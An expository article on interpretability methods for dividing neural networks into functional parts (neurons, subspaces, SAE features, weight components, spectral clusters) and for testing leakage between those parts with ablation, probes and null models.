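# Dividing a neural network into functional parts and testing for leakage between them

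## What a part of a network is, and what counts as a leak

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the function on examples, measures the error, and shifts each value slightly to reduce it. No one plans where each job is done in the trained network, and nothing in it marks where one job stops and another starts. Researchers still try to divide networks into parts with distinct roles, because a part with a known role is easier to study than the whole and could let an engineer repair or remove one ability without affecting the others. Any such division is a guess about how the network works. Testing it means checking that the parts are real and looking for information or influence that crosses between them.

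### Units, weights and the residual stream

The basic element is the *neuron*, which holds a single number, its *activation*. To compute a neuron's activation, the network multiplies the activation of each neuron feeding into it by the *weight* of that connection, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum (a common one turns negative sums into zero). Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed once training ends. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer takes its input from earlier ones. In a *recurrent* network, a layer also feeds back into itself over several time steps.

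Almost all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel shared by all the layers. Each block of the transformer reads the stream and writes to it twice. First, *attention heads* working in parallel move information from one token's stream to another's. Then a layer of ordinary neurons, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. A layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights and writes to it by adding a vector. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have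 added, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later one cancels it.

A *unit* is the smallest element that a division assigns to a part. It can be a neuron, an attention head, a single weight, a *direction* (a fixed mixture of many neurons' activations) or a *feature* (which tracks some recognisable property of the input). A *part* is either a set of units that someone proposes as having its own role or a *subspace*, meaning all the activity patterns that a chosen set of directions can produce. A *partition* is a division that puts every unit in exactly one part. A part need not have any neurons to itself. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) point out in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that two independent computations can each spread across every neuron in a layer and still occupy separate subspaces.

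### Why influence rarely falls to zero

Every layer adds to the same stream, so any earlier layer can influence any later one, however many lie between them. Elhage and colleagues express the strength of that influence as a *virtual weight*, the product W_I W_O, where W_O is the matrix by which the earlier layer writes to the stream and W_I is the matrix by which the later layer reads from it. Two layers have no effective connection only if this product is exactly zero, which means that the later layer reads none of the directions that the earlier one writes.

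Two attention heads can easily write to subspaces with nothing in common, because a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a residual stream that may have tens of thousands. But the stream has too few dimensions for every neuron to write to its own. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1. Networks can represent more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called *superposition*. A layer that reads one of two overlapping directions also picks up a little of the other.

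Individual weights are seldom zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) classes even mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, as dense, because almost all their weights are nonzero. The exceptions are experimental models whose training forces most weights to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a zero weight contributes nothing to a model's behaviour, so two parts of such a model can have no connection between them. In other models, the separation between parts is a matter of degree.

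In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) multiplied out the paths through a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, and they estimated how much removing each one would change the model's predictions. Among the weights connecting one token, "IN", to the model's possible outputs, the effect varied by ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between the weights that matter and those that do not. A weight's size was a poor guide to its effect, since the largest of these weights makes the continuation "utions" more likely, which never follows "IN" in the training data, and had an effect about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from the same token.

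Many of these connections are negligible. When Turner and colleagues deleted the least effective 70 per cent of all virtual weights, the model's prediction error rose by about 0.01 nats, which is small next to its final training error of about 3.33. Yet only 12.7 per cent of the weights in a random sample were dead. The model is tiny, and nobody has made the same measurement across a large one, where many more layers share the stream. But the result does show that this model had no natural boundary between negligible and real connections, so someone had to choose one.

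### Simon's building

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classical account of parts without sharp borders. Simon describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Its rooms are separated by good but imperfect insulation, and each room is divided into cubicles by partitions that insulate poorly. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, temperatures within each room are nearly equal, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

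A table can list the rate at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles per degree of temperature difference. Grouping the cubicles by room puts all the large numbers into square blocks along the table's diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small bound ε. Simon calls a system with such a table *nearly decomposable*. He concludes that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to follow the whole building over the long run.

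The observer picks ε, and a different choice can yield different parts. Simon says that the number of systems that qualify depends on how good an approximation one insists on. With ε just below the strength of a covalent bond, for example, a collection of atoms divides into molecules. He also admits an exception, the consumption side of an economy, which has strong links to most other sectors and so belongs to no single block. Language models may have a similar hub that does not fit well into any partition. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts neurons into groups by function and reports a central hub for tasks such as linguistics and translation, where the other groups meet.

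*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies Simon's idea to artificial networks, where it guarantees less than it does for heat. Heat crosses a well-insulated wall slowly, at a rate proportional to the temperature difference. But a neuron's response can be sharply nonlinear, so a small input at the right point may change the network's answer completely.

### Weakly connected, specialised, isolated

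People who call a network modular may mean any of three things. *Structural modularity* means that connections are strong within parts and weak between them. *Functional specialisation* means that each part matters for some tasks and not for others. *Isolation* means that nothing passes between the parts. In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) find no universally agreed definition of modularity, and list limited interaction and specialisation as separate properties that different fields associate with the word. These meanings are easy to conflate. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) defines a modular system by the strength of its connections, and in the next sentence describes typical modules as specialised, sparsely interacting and largely autonomous. This description may fit typical modules, but evidence about connections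 does not show that modules have the other properties.

Two parts of a network can be weakly connected without being isolated. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) joined two recurrent halves of 100 neurons each and gave each half its own handwritten digit. The network has to output one of the digits when both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half can recognise its own digit unaided, but to determine which digit to output, the halves must share one bit, namely whether a digit is odd or even.

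The standard score for structural modularity, Q, compares the share of connections that fall inside parts with the share expected from random wiring. For this network, Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), where p is the fraction of possible connections between the halves that exist. In the version with the fewest connections between the halves, only one of the 10,000 possible in each direction exists, and Q is 0.4999 out of a maximum of 0.5. The wiring is about as divided as it can be in a connected network, but any version that gets the task right must still send the bit across, and that bit decides which digit comes out.

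Weakly connected halves did not necessarily specialise. On two of Béna and Goodman's three measures, specialisation began to rise only once Q passed 0.49, and at 0.35 there was little or none on any of the three. A high Q can make the halves look more separate than they are, since a hundred connections still run in each direction at Q = 0.49. In a later version with 25 neurons per half, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) again reports only weak specialisation at scores above 0.4.

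The same example shows that parts can be specialised without being isolated. Suppose training has gone perfectly, so that the left half recognises only the left digit and the right half only the right one. Removing either half destroys one skill and spares the other, but the bit that encodes whether a digit is odd or even still passes from one half to the other.

Results in larger models are similar but less clear-cut. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physics and social reasoning. The study used *ablation*, which removes the contribution of a unit or part by replacing its activity with zero, its average, or its value on another input. Ablating the 0.1 per cent of neurons most important to a domain cut accuracy in that domain by 18.2 to 26.4 per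 cent, depending on the model. Ablating a matched set chosen for another domain cut it by 2.1 to 3.8 per cent. These results are good evidence of specialisation but not of isolation, because the cross-domain loss is above zero and an accuracy test detects only influences large enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Three forms of leakage

*Leakage* is anything that crosses a proposed boundary but should not cross it under the claim of separation, so what counts as a leak depends on the claim. In the two-digit network, the task requires the odd-or-even bit to cross, so that bit is not a leak, but the identity of the digit would be. A connection between the halves carries a real number at each of five time steps, and the wiring does not limit it to that one bit.

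*Cross-talk* is leakage of influence while the network runs. It occurs when changing the activity of one part changes how another does its task. Detecting it requires an intervention, such as ablating the left half and measuring whether the right half becomes less accurate on its own digit. If accuracy falls, the right half depended on the left, but the test doesn't show what it needed from the left. It may have relied only on a steady background signal that carried no information about any digit.

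*Decodable information* is whatever a *probe*, a small, separately trained model, can recover from a part's activations, whether or not the network uses it. For example, researchers can train a probe to identify the left digit from the right half's activity and compare its accuracy with chance. Probes succeed easily, sometimes for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Béna and Goodman found that a retrained readout could recognise digits very well from a half whose recurrent weights were random and untrained, because the raw image was still present in the activity. They could learn about the effects of training only after restricting the signal to five neurons.

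The chance baseline for a leakage test has to account for how the inputs are paired. For each left digit, Béna and Goodman excluded two of the ten possible right digits, to keep the answer unambiguous and the two outcomes balanced. Someone who sees only the right digit can therefore rule out two candidates for the left one and guess correctly 12.5 per cent of the time, rather than the 10 per cent of a naive baseline. The extra 2.5 points are due to the pairing and are not evidence of a leak.

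*Training leakage* happens earlier, while the network is learning, when knowledge from one domain's data is stored outside the part assigned to that domain. Suppose engineers assign one part of a language model to chemistry and train the whole model on mixed text. To test for training leakage, they delete the chemistry part and compare the remaining model's performance on chemistry questions with that of a similar model trained without the chemistry data. If the remaining model does better, some of the chemistry knowledge was stored outside the deleted part. Finding no cross-talk would not rule out training leakage, because the rest of the network can use knowledge stored there without any signal from the chemistry part.

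### The order of work

Testing a division starts with choosing the units, because a border that is invisible among neurons may be clear among directions. The researcher then divides the network by weights or by activity. Any grouping method will return groups, so the researcher next checks the division against a *null model*, a randomised comparison that shows what score a network without real parts would get. Ablating each part in turn and recording the harm to every task in a *damage matrix* is worthwhile only after this check. The pattern to hope for is a *double dissociation*, in which removing part A harms task A but not task B, and removing part B does the reverse. Probes then measure what information each part holds about the other's task. Tracing, the last step before judging the results, follows a leak along the units and connections that carry it. It is slow, and is most useful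 once ablation or a probe has shown that there is something to follow.

A claim that two parts are separate can be judged only if it specifies the tasks, the inputs and how large a leak is acceptable. The tasks matter because ablation measures damage only to the abilities that researchers test, and two parts may be separate for recognising digits but closely joined for comparing them. The inputs matter because, as Turner and colleagues note, components that never act together on ordinary data can still have a large virtual weight between them. They found that many such weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, went unused across millions of tokens, but an unusual input could activate one. The acceptable size matters because influence rarely falls to zero, so a claim of no leakage is usually either false or means only that any leak was too small for the test to detect.

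A falsifiable claim about the two-digit network might be that, on digit pairs drawn evenly from the allowed combinations, ablating the left half lowers the right half's accuracy on its own digit by no more than one percentage point, and a probe on the right half identifies the left digit at most 25 per cent of the time. The limit is 25 per cent because knowing the right digit leaves eight candidates for the left one, and the permitted odd-or-even bit cuts these to four. A probe that reliably exceeds this limit is using information that should not have crossed to the right half.

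## Choosing the units to divide: neurons, directions, features or weights

Whether a network appears to have parts can depend entirely on which units someone chooses to divide. For example, suppose a layer of two hidden neurons passes on two independent signals, a and b, each with variance 1. One neuron carries a to the first output and the other carries b to the second. Zeroing either neuron destroys one output and leaves the other intact, so the layer divides cleanly in two.

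Now rotate the layer by 45 degrees (and flip one axis, which keeps the formulas tidy), so that the neurons hold

h1 = (a + b)/√2 and h2 = (a − b)/√2,

and adjust the outgoing weights so that the outputs are (h1 + h2)/√2 and (h1 − h2)/√2. These are still a and b, so the function is the same as before. But zeroing h1 now leaves the outputs at (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2. Each has lost half its variance, and half of what remains comes from the wrong signal. Judged by its neurons, the layer no longer has parts, and a clusterability score computed from its weights would agree.

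Removing a direction instead of a neuron separates the two outputs again. The activity along the direction (1,1)/√2 is (h1 + h2)/√2, which equals a. Subtracting the component along this direction leaves b/√2 in the first neuron and −b/√2 in the second, so the first output falls to zero and the second is still b.

### What a nonlinearity rules out

This works because every step in the example is linear. In most networks, each neuron also applies a nonlinear function to its own sum. Rotating the sums before this *elementwise nonlinearity* and undoing the rotation afterwards generally changes the result. Suppose the function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero, and let a = 1 and b = −1. The original network outputs 1 and 0. In the rotated network, h1 is 0 and h2 is √2. Neither is negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the network outputs 1 and −1.

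*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey et al., 2022) identifies which linear changes each nonlinearity allows. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), it found that ReLU allows only reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the second change, in which multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the layer's function the same. Neither change mixes neurons, so both preserve any grouping of them.

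The nonlinearity therefore distinguishes the neurons' axes from all others, which makes them a *privileged basis*. But training may still give a neuron more than one function, and a researcher can still rotate a layer's activations, remove a direction and rotate them back before the network continues.

### Three levels of search

Saha and colleagues built a systematic test on this idea. They multiply a layer's activations h by a matrix Q to get new coordinates, z = Qh, and cut z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else. The test has three levels, which differ in what Q may do:

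- A *permutation* only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- An *orthogonal* map can rotate the layer but preserves all lengths and angles.
- A *bounded invertible* map can also stretch and shear it, up to a limit on the *condition number*, which is the ratio of the map's greatest stretch to its smallest.

The levels are nested, since every permutation is orthogonal and every orthogonal map is invertible.

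A small example shows what the third level adds. If two neurons hold a + b and b, the layer carries a along the direction (1,0) and b along (1,1). These directions meet at 45 degrees, and a rotation preserves that angle, so it cannot put each signal in its own coordinate. Subtracting the second neuron from the first leaves a in the first coordinate and b in the second. This map is invertible, with a condition number of about 2.6.

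For recurrent networks, the researchers train Q together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

L_task(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L_task(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λL_reg.

Here y_A and y_B are the correct answers on the two tasks, and L_reg keeps Q within its level. The loss favors blocks that contain enough to do their own task but does not penalize them for being useful on the other task, so the later ablation tests a property that the loss did not directly optimize.

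For vision and language models, the objective is instead *contrastive*, which means it uses pairs of inputs that match in one respect and differ in another. A sentence and its paraphrase should be close together in the semantics block, and two sentences with the same grammar but different words should be close in the syntax block.

### The dissociation index

To test a trained division of a recurrent network, Saha and colleagues zero one block at every time step, map back to the neurons and let the network carry on. They score the result with a double dissociation index:

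DDI = max( min(Δ1_sel, Δ2_sel) − max(Δ1_col, Δ2_col), 0 ).

Δ_sel is the accuracy a task loses when its own block is removed, and Δ_col is the collateral loss when the other block is removed. The index is the smaller of the two Δ_sel values minus the larger of the two Δ_col values.

In one of their tasks, a network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue indicates which to report. The intact network gets 87.2 per cent right on both. Without the motion block it gets 50.8 per cent on motion and 83.6 on colour, and without the colour block it gets 84.6 on motion and 55.8 on colour. The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the collateral losses are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is the smaller intended loss minus the larger collateral loss, 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. In principle it can approach 1, but guessing between two answers is right half the time, so destroying either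 skill here lowers accuracy by only about 37 points. A score of 0.28 is therefore high for this task, and scores from tasks with different chance levels are not directly comparable.

Only the invertible maps succeeded, while permutations and rotations scored near zero at every block size from 2 to 50 dimensions. The blocks also had to be large enough, since the index levelled off only at about 15 to 20 of the layer's 256 dimensions. A single direction predicted the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77), but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

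The main experiment used networks of 256 neurons trained on eleven tasks at once. Saha and colleagues tried to separate "Anti", in which the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, from "DM1", in which it reports the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which maps each neuron's summed input into the range from −1 to 1.

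| Units | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, assigned by how much their activity varies in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear (bounded invertible) subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, a learned permutation did little better than the simple assignment of neurons, at 0.08. Someone who ablated only neurons would conclude that these networks have no separate parts for the two tasks, but ablating subspaces would lead to the opposite conclusion. Both kinds of network have an elementwise nonlinearity, so a privileged basis alone does not make neurons the right units.

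In the softplus column, the linear score (0.70) is lower than the orthogonal score (0.73). Every rotation is also an invertible linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. The search evidently does not always find the best map, and a low score may mean only that it missed a better one.

### Where there was no ablation

The abstract of the same paper says that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, dissociate "under subspace ablation". For these models, the methods section describes a retrieval test and no ablation. The test finds the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence within one block and counts how many share the relevant property.

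Freer maps usually did better on this test, too. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style block were 1.1 times as likely as neighbours in the content block to share the image's style when Q was a permutation. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with an invertible map. In the ResNet family, an older type of vision model, even invertible maps barely separated style from content. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the semantics block's advantage at finding paraphrases rose from 0.16 with a permutation to 0.67 with a rotation, on a scale where 1 is complete selectivity. An invertible map did no better than a rotation, at 0.66.

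Retrieval shows where information is easy to find, but not whether removing a block would make the model lose one ability and keep the other. Saha and colleagues name that test as a natural next step. Retrieval can also understate leakage, because a direction that the map has shrunk barely affects distances between neighbours. Some of the vision maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, so content information could remain in the style block at a tiny scale, where a probe might still recover it. Only the recurrent networks therefore support the claim of double dissociation.

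### Does a freer search find parts that are not there?

A permutation of 256 neurons only determines which neuron goes into which block. A rotation has 32,640 adjustable angles, and a general matrix has 65,536 adjustable entries. With that much freedom, we should expect some improvement over neurons whether or not the network has parts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Finding such a map is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Linear maps are much more restricted, but researchers disagree about whether they are restricted enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists find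 arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others find them needlessly restrictive.

Saha and colleagues ran each ablation on 500 held-out trials per task, which guards against a map that only fits quirks of its training trials but does not correct for picking the best of many settings. The linear scores of 0.47 and 0.70 are best cases, because after rounding they equal the highest values in a sweep over block sizes and condition-number limits. During training, the researchers also kept the version of the map that scored highest on a stand-in for the index. This stand-in added up the intended losses and ignored the collateral ones.

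Comparisons with null models address more of the objection. In ten networks trained on the motion-and-colour task, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261, while random maps with exactly the same set of stretches averaged 0.0009. The random maps are an easy null to beat because no one optimised them for anything. Repeating the whole search with shuffled answers is a fairer test, and gave an index of 0.010. But the readouts have nothing to learn from shuffled answers, so this result shows that the search cannot create a dissociation from noise, though it might still exaggerate a weak one.

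A better control uses real tasks that should not separate. Saha and colleagues paired DM1 with two variants, one that adds a delay between the stimuli and one that requires the network to ignore a second set of stimuli. Both share DM1's core comparison. Across every linear setting they tried, the highest index for either pair was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. These overlapping tasks did not separate even though the network receives a separate cue for each task, which rules out the simpler explanation that removing a block could break Anti just by removing its cue.

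The objection still partly applies. The shuffled-answer control was run on the motion-and-colour networks, not on the tanh networks that produced the 0.47, and Anti and DM1 were a favourable pair, chosen because they share no computation. Anyone who repeats the test should run the same search, with the same number of settings, on a null at each level and report how far the real score exceeds the null score.

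Subspaces have other drawbacks as units. The researcher must name the two functions in advance, and the search gives no information about any others. Removing the residual block from the motion-and-colour networks cut accuracy on both tasks to about 72 per cent, so that block affects both tasks. An intervention on a subspace can also change behaviour through directions that the network does not normally use, and researchers need to guard against this misleading effect in any ablation.

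### Neurons and learned features

Neurons don't have to be searched for, and ablating one removes exactly what the network computed there. They may also be better units in language models than many researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, which should continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the gap between the two verbs' scores, set all but the top-ranked units to their average activity, and measured how much of the gap remained. Keeping about 200 MLP neurons preserved nearly all of the gap, which matched the performance of learned features.

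Results depend heavily on where one measures. Arora and colleagues recorded each neuron just after its nonlinearity. When they instead used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after a matrix had mixed the neurons together, they needed about 100 times as many units. These mixed coordinates are not a privileged basis. This may also explain why permutations did so badly in Saha and colleagues' language models. That test used a layer's representation averaged over tokens. In a transformer, a layer's representation usually means the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons with their own nonlinearity.

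Arora and colleagues used only simple sentence templates, and neurons fell somewhat behind learned features until the researchers switched to a newer way of estimating effects. They also did not test whether the 200 neurons matter for anything besides agreement, so the agreement circuit could share all its neurons with other circuits.

Learned features usually come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. Each entry in the list is a feature. The longer list lets an SAE separate features that overlap in superposition, and researchers don't have to name the tasks first. But the rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly. Dividing the features into parts leaves this error unassigned, and information can leak between parts through it.

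The features also depend on the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes an SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token, while the unstable ones have little effect individually. The unstable features also reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds, but different SAEs divide these subspaces into different features. A boundary between two unstable features in the same subspace may therefore vanish when the seed changes, so it is safer to keep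 the whole subspace on one side.

### Components of the weights

All these units describe a network's activity, whereas *parameter decomposition* divides its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that the weights are the place to look for a network's mechanisms because training writes them there. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into components that add up to the original. For each input, the method estimates which components matter most, keeps only those, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It also aims to make each component as simple as possible.

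Storing many copies of a whole network's weights takes a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces this by splitting each weight matrix into *rank-one* pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A second network is trained to predict how important each piece is on a given input, and the training checks these predictions by ablating the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to small transformers.

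*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which adds an adversarial search for the most harmful combination of ablations. A piece with predicted importance g may keep any fraction of its strength between g and 1, and the output should hardly change whichever fractions the search selects. Removing all the unimportant pieces together would be a weaker test, because two pieces that cancel each other out can be removed together without effect even if removing either one alone would change the output.

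Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were used at all, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. When they raised the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Comparable activation-based methods kept splitting their features into narrower ones as more features were made available, so the size of any part built from those features depends partly on how many features someone chose to make available.

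The pieces also raise doubts about using *attention heads* as units, although heads are convenient because the architecture defines them and each can be switched off alone. In this model, no piece of the matrices that determine where to attend was confined to one head. One head in the second layer attended mostly to the previous token, and a researcher might well label it the part that does this. But other heads in the layer did some of this too, and the behavior came from a single pair of pieces spanning several heads. Deleting the interaction between those two pieces destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them.

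However, VPD's pieces are far from cleanly separate. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the unimportant pieces at random, the model predicted text only as well as the original had after 27 per cent of its training compute. An opponent searching for harmful combinations did much more damage. KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved, reached 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320. Ablating the wrong combination of pieces that VPD labels irrelevant to an input can thus change the answer drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because an opponent can exploit faint interference that ordinary use would never bring out. This is reasonable for explaining typical behaviour, but anyone claiming that nothing crosses a boundary would have to specify which ablations the claim covers.

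The pieces also vary with the random seed. Between two runs, each piece's similarity to its closest match averaged 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical and untrained pieces score 0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct decomposition exists.

Rank-one pieces are also too small to serve as parts, so someone has to group them. VPD's grouping method merges pieces that tend to matter on the same inputs, and a setting called α controls how readily it does so. For two equally common pieces, where c is the chance that one matters given that the other does, merging pays if

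α < c/(1 − c) × log₂(k)/2,

where k is the number of groups. With 10,000 groups, an α of 1 merges pieces that coincide more than about 13 per cent of the time, and an α of 10 requires about 60 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, since they could interpret most pieces without grouping them. For a partition it matters much more, because two pieces that coincide 30 per cent of the time fall into the same part at one setting and into different parts at the other.

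## Dividing the network by its weights

The weights of a trained network give the strength of every connection between its neurons, so the most direct way to divide the network is to group neurons that share strong connections. This requires no data and no decision about which tasks matter. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) developed a procedure for this in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, and later studies have adapted it.

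### From a network to clusters

The procedure first turns the network into a *graph*, a set of points joined by lines called edges. Each neuron is a point, including the input pixels and the outputs, and each connection between adjacent layers is an edge. An edge's strength is the absolute value of its weight, so weights of +3 and −3 count as equally strong. In a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters across an image, the points are the filters' output channels, and an edge's strength is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the filter slice that links two channels.

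*Spectral clustering* looks for k groups of neurons with weak connections between them. Comparing every possible grouping would take far too long, so the algorithm solves an easier problem. Let A be the matrix of edge strengths, and let D be the diagonal matrix of each neuron's *degree*, the total strength of its edges. The algorithm finds the k eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. The k eigenvectors give every neuron k coordinates, and *k-means*, a standard method for grouping nearby points, sorts the neurons into k clusters. If the network consisted of k disconnected pieces, all the neurons in a piece would have the same coordinates.

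The number of clusters, k, has to be chosen. Filan and colleagues used 12 for most experiments. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) sets k by the largest gap between consecutive sorted eigenvalues. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) tries every k from 2 to 10 with five random starts each and keeps the partition with the best score. As with Saha and colleagues' search for subspaces, a null model needs the same search, here 45 attempts.

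### Three scores for a division

Filan and colleagues score a partition into clusters X₁ to X_k by its *normalised cut*, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ cut(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ).

Here cut(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of its neurons' degrees. The n-cut divided by k is the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads out of it. The n-cut is 0 when the k clusters are disconnected from each other, and about k − 1 when the network is divided into k equal parts without regard to the weights.

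For example, suppose two clusters each contain three neurons in one layer and three in the next. All nine connections inside each cluster have weight 1, and two connections of weight 1 cross between the clusters. Each connection inside a cluster counts twice in the volume because both its ends are in the cluster, so each volume is 2 × 9 + 2 = 20. The crossing connections have a total weight of 2, so the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2.

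The Q from the two-digit network, known as *Newman's Q*, is the most widely used score. In full, it is

Q = (1/M) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ) δᵢⱼ.

M is the sum of all the entries in A. Pᵢⱼ is the strength expected between neurons i and j if someone rewired the network at random but kept every neuron's degree. δᵢⱼ is 1 when both neurons are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. Without the Pᵢⱼ term, the best partition would put every neuron in one cluster, as *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) points out. In the example, 0.9 of the strength lies inside clusters and random wiring would put 0.5 there, so Q is 0.4. The maximum for g equal clusters is 1 − 1/g, or 0.5 here. Maximizing Q can also merge small parts of a large network, a problem called the resolution limit.

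The formula for Béna and Goodman's two-digit network follows from the same subtraction. Each half of the network has n² internal connections and sends pn² to the other half, so the internal share of connections is 1/(1 + p). Subtracting the expected share of 1/2 gives (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)).

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, introduced a *clusterability* score, C, for a single weight matrix W. They sort the matrix's input neurons and output neurons into k clusters each, and C is the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters:

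C = Σ(W² inside clusters) / Σ(all W²).

In the example, C is 18/20, or 0.9. Replacing the two crossing connections with one of weight 2 would leave the n-cut and Q unchanged but lower C to 18/22, or about 0.82. Golechha and colleagues wanted a score that penalises large crossing weights more heavily and that training can improve directly by gradient descent. Unlike Q, C does not subtract the value expected by chance, which is 1/k for k equal clusters and higher for unequal ones.

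### What clustering finds in trained networks

Filan and colleagues trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each to classify small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They then *pruned* the networks, setting weights to zero until 10 per cent remained. They also tested small CNNs and several well-known image classifiers, including some that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

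An uneven distribution of weights can create clusters by itself. To control for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the entries of each layer's weight matrix and clustered the result, usually for 50 shuffled copies of each network. A copy has exactly the same weights in each layer, but in random places. Dividing their n-cuts by 12 gives the average share of connection strength that leaves a cluster:

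| Network | Trained | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| MLP, digits, pruned, with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small CNN, digits, pruned | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 67.8% | 30.0% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned, with dropout | 52.8% | 66.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 24.2% | 24.5% |

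(VGG, ResNet and Inception are families of CNNs, CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs, and *dropout* silences random neurons during training.)

Every pruned MLP in the first two rows had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its copies. Before training, 85 to 87 per cent of the connection strength left a cluster, so training and pruning made these networks more clusterable. But most of the strength still runs between clusters. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

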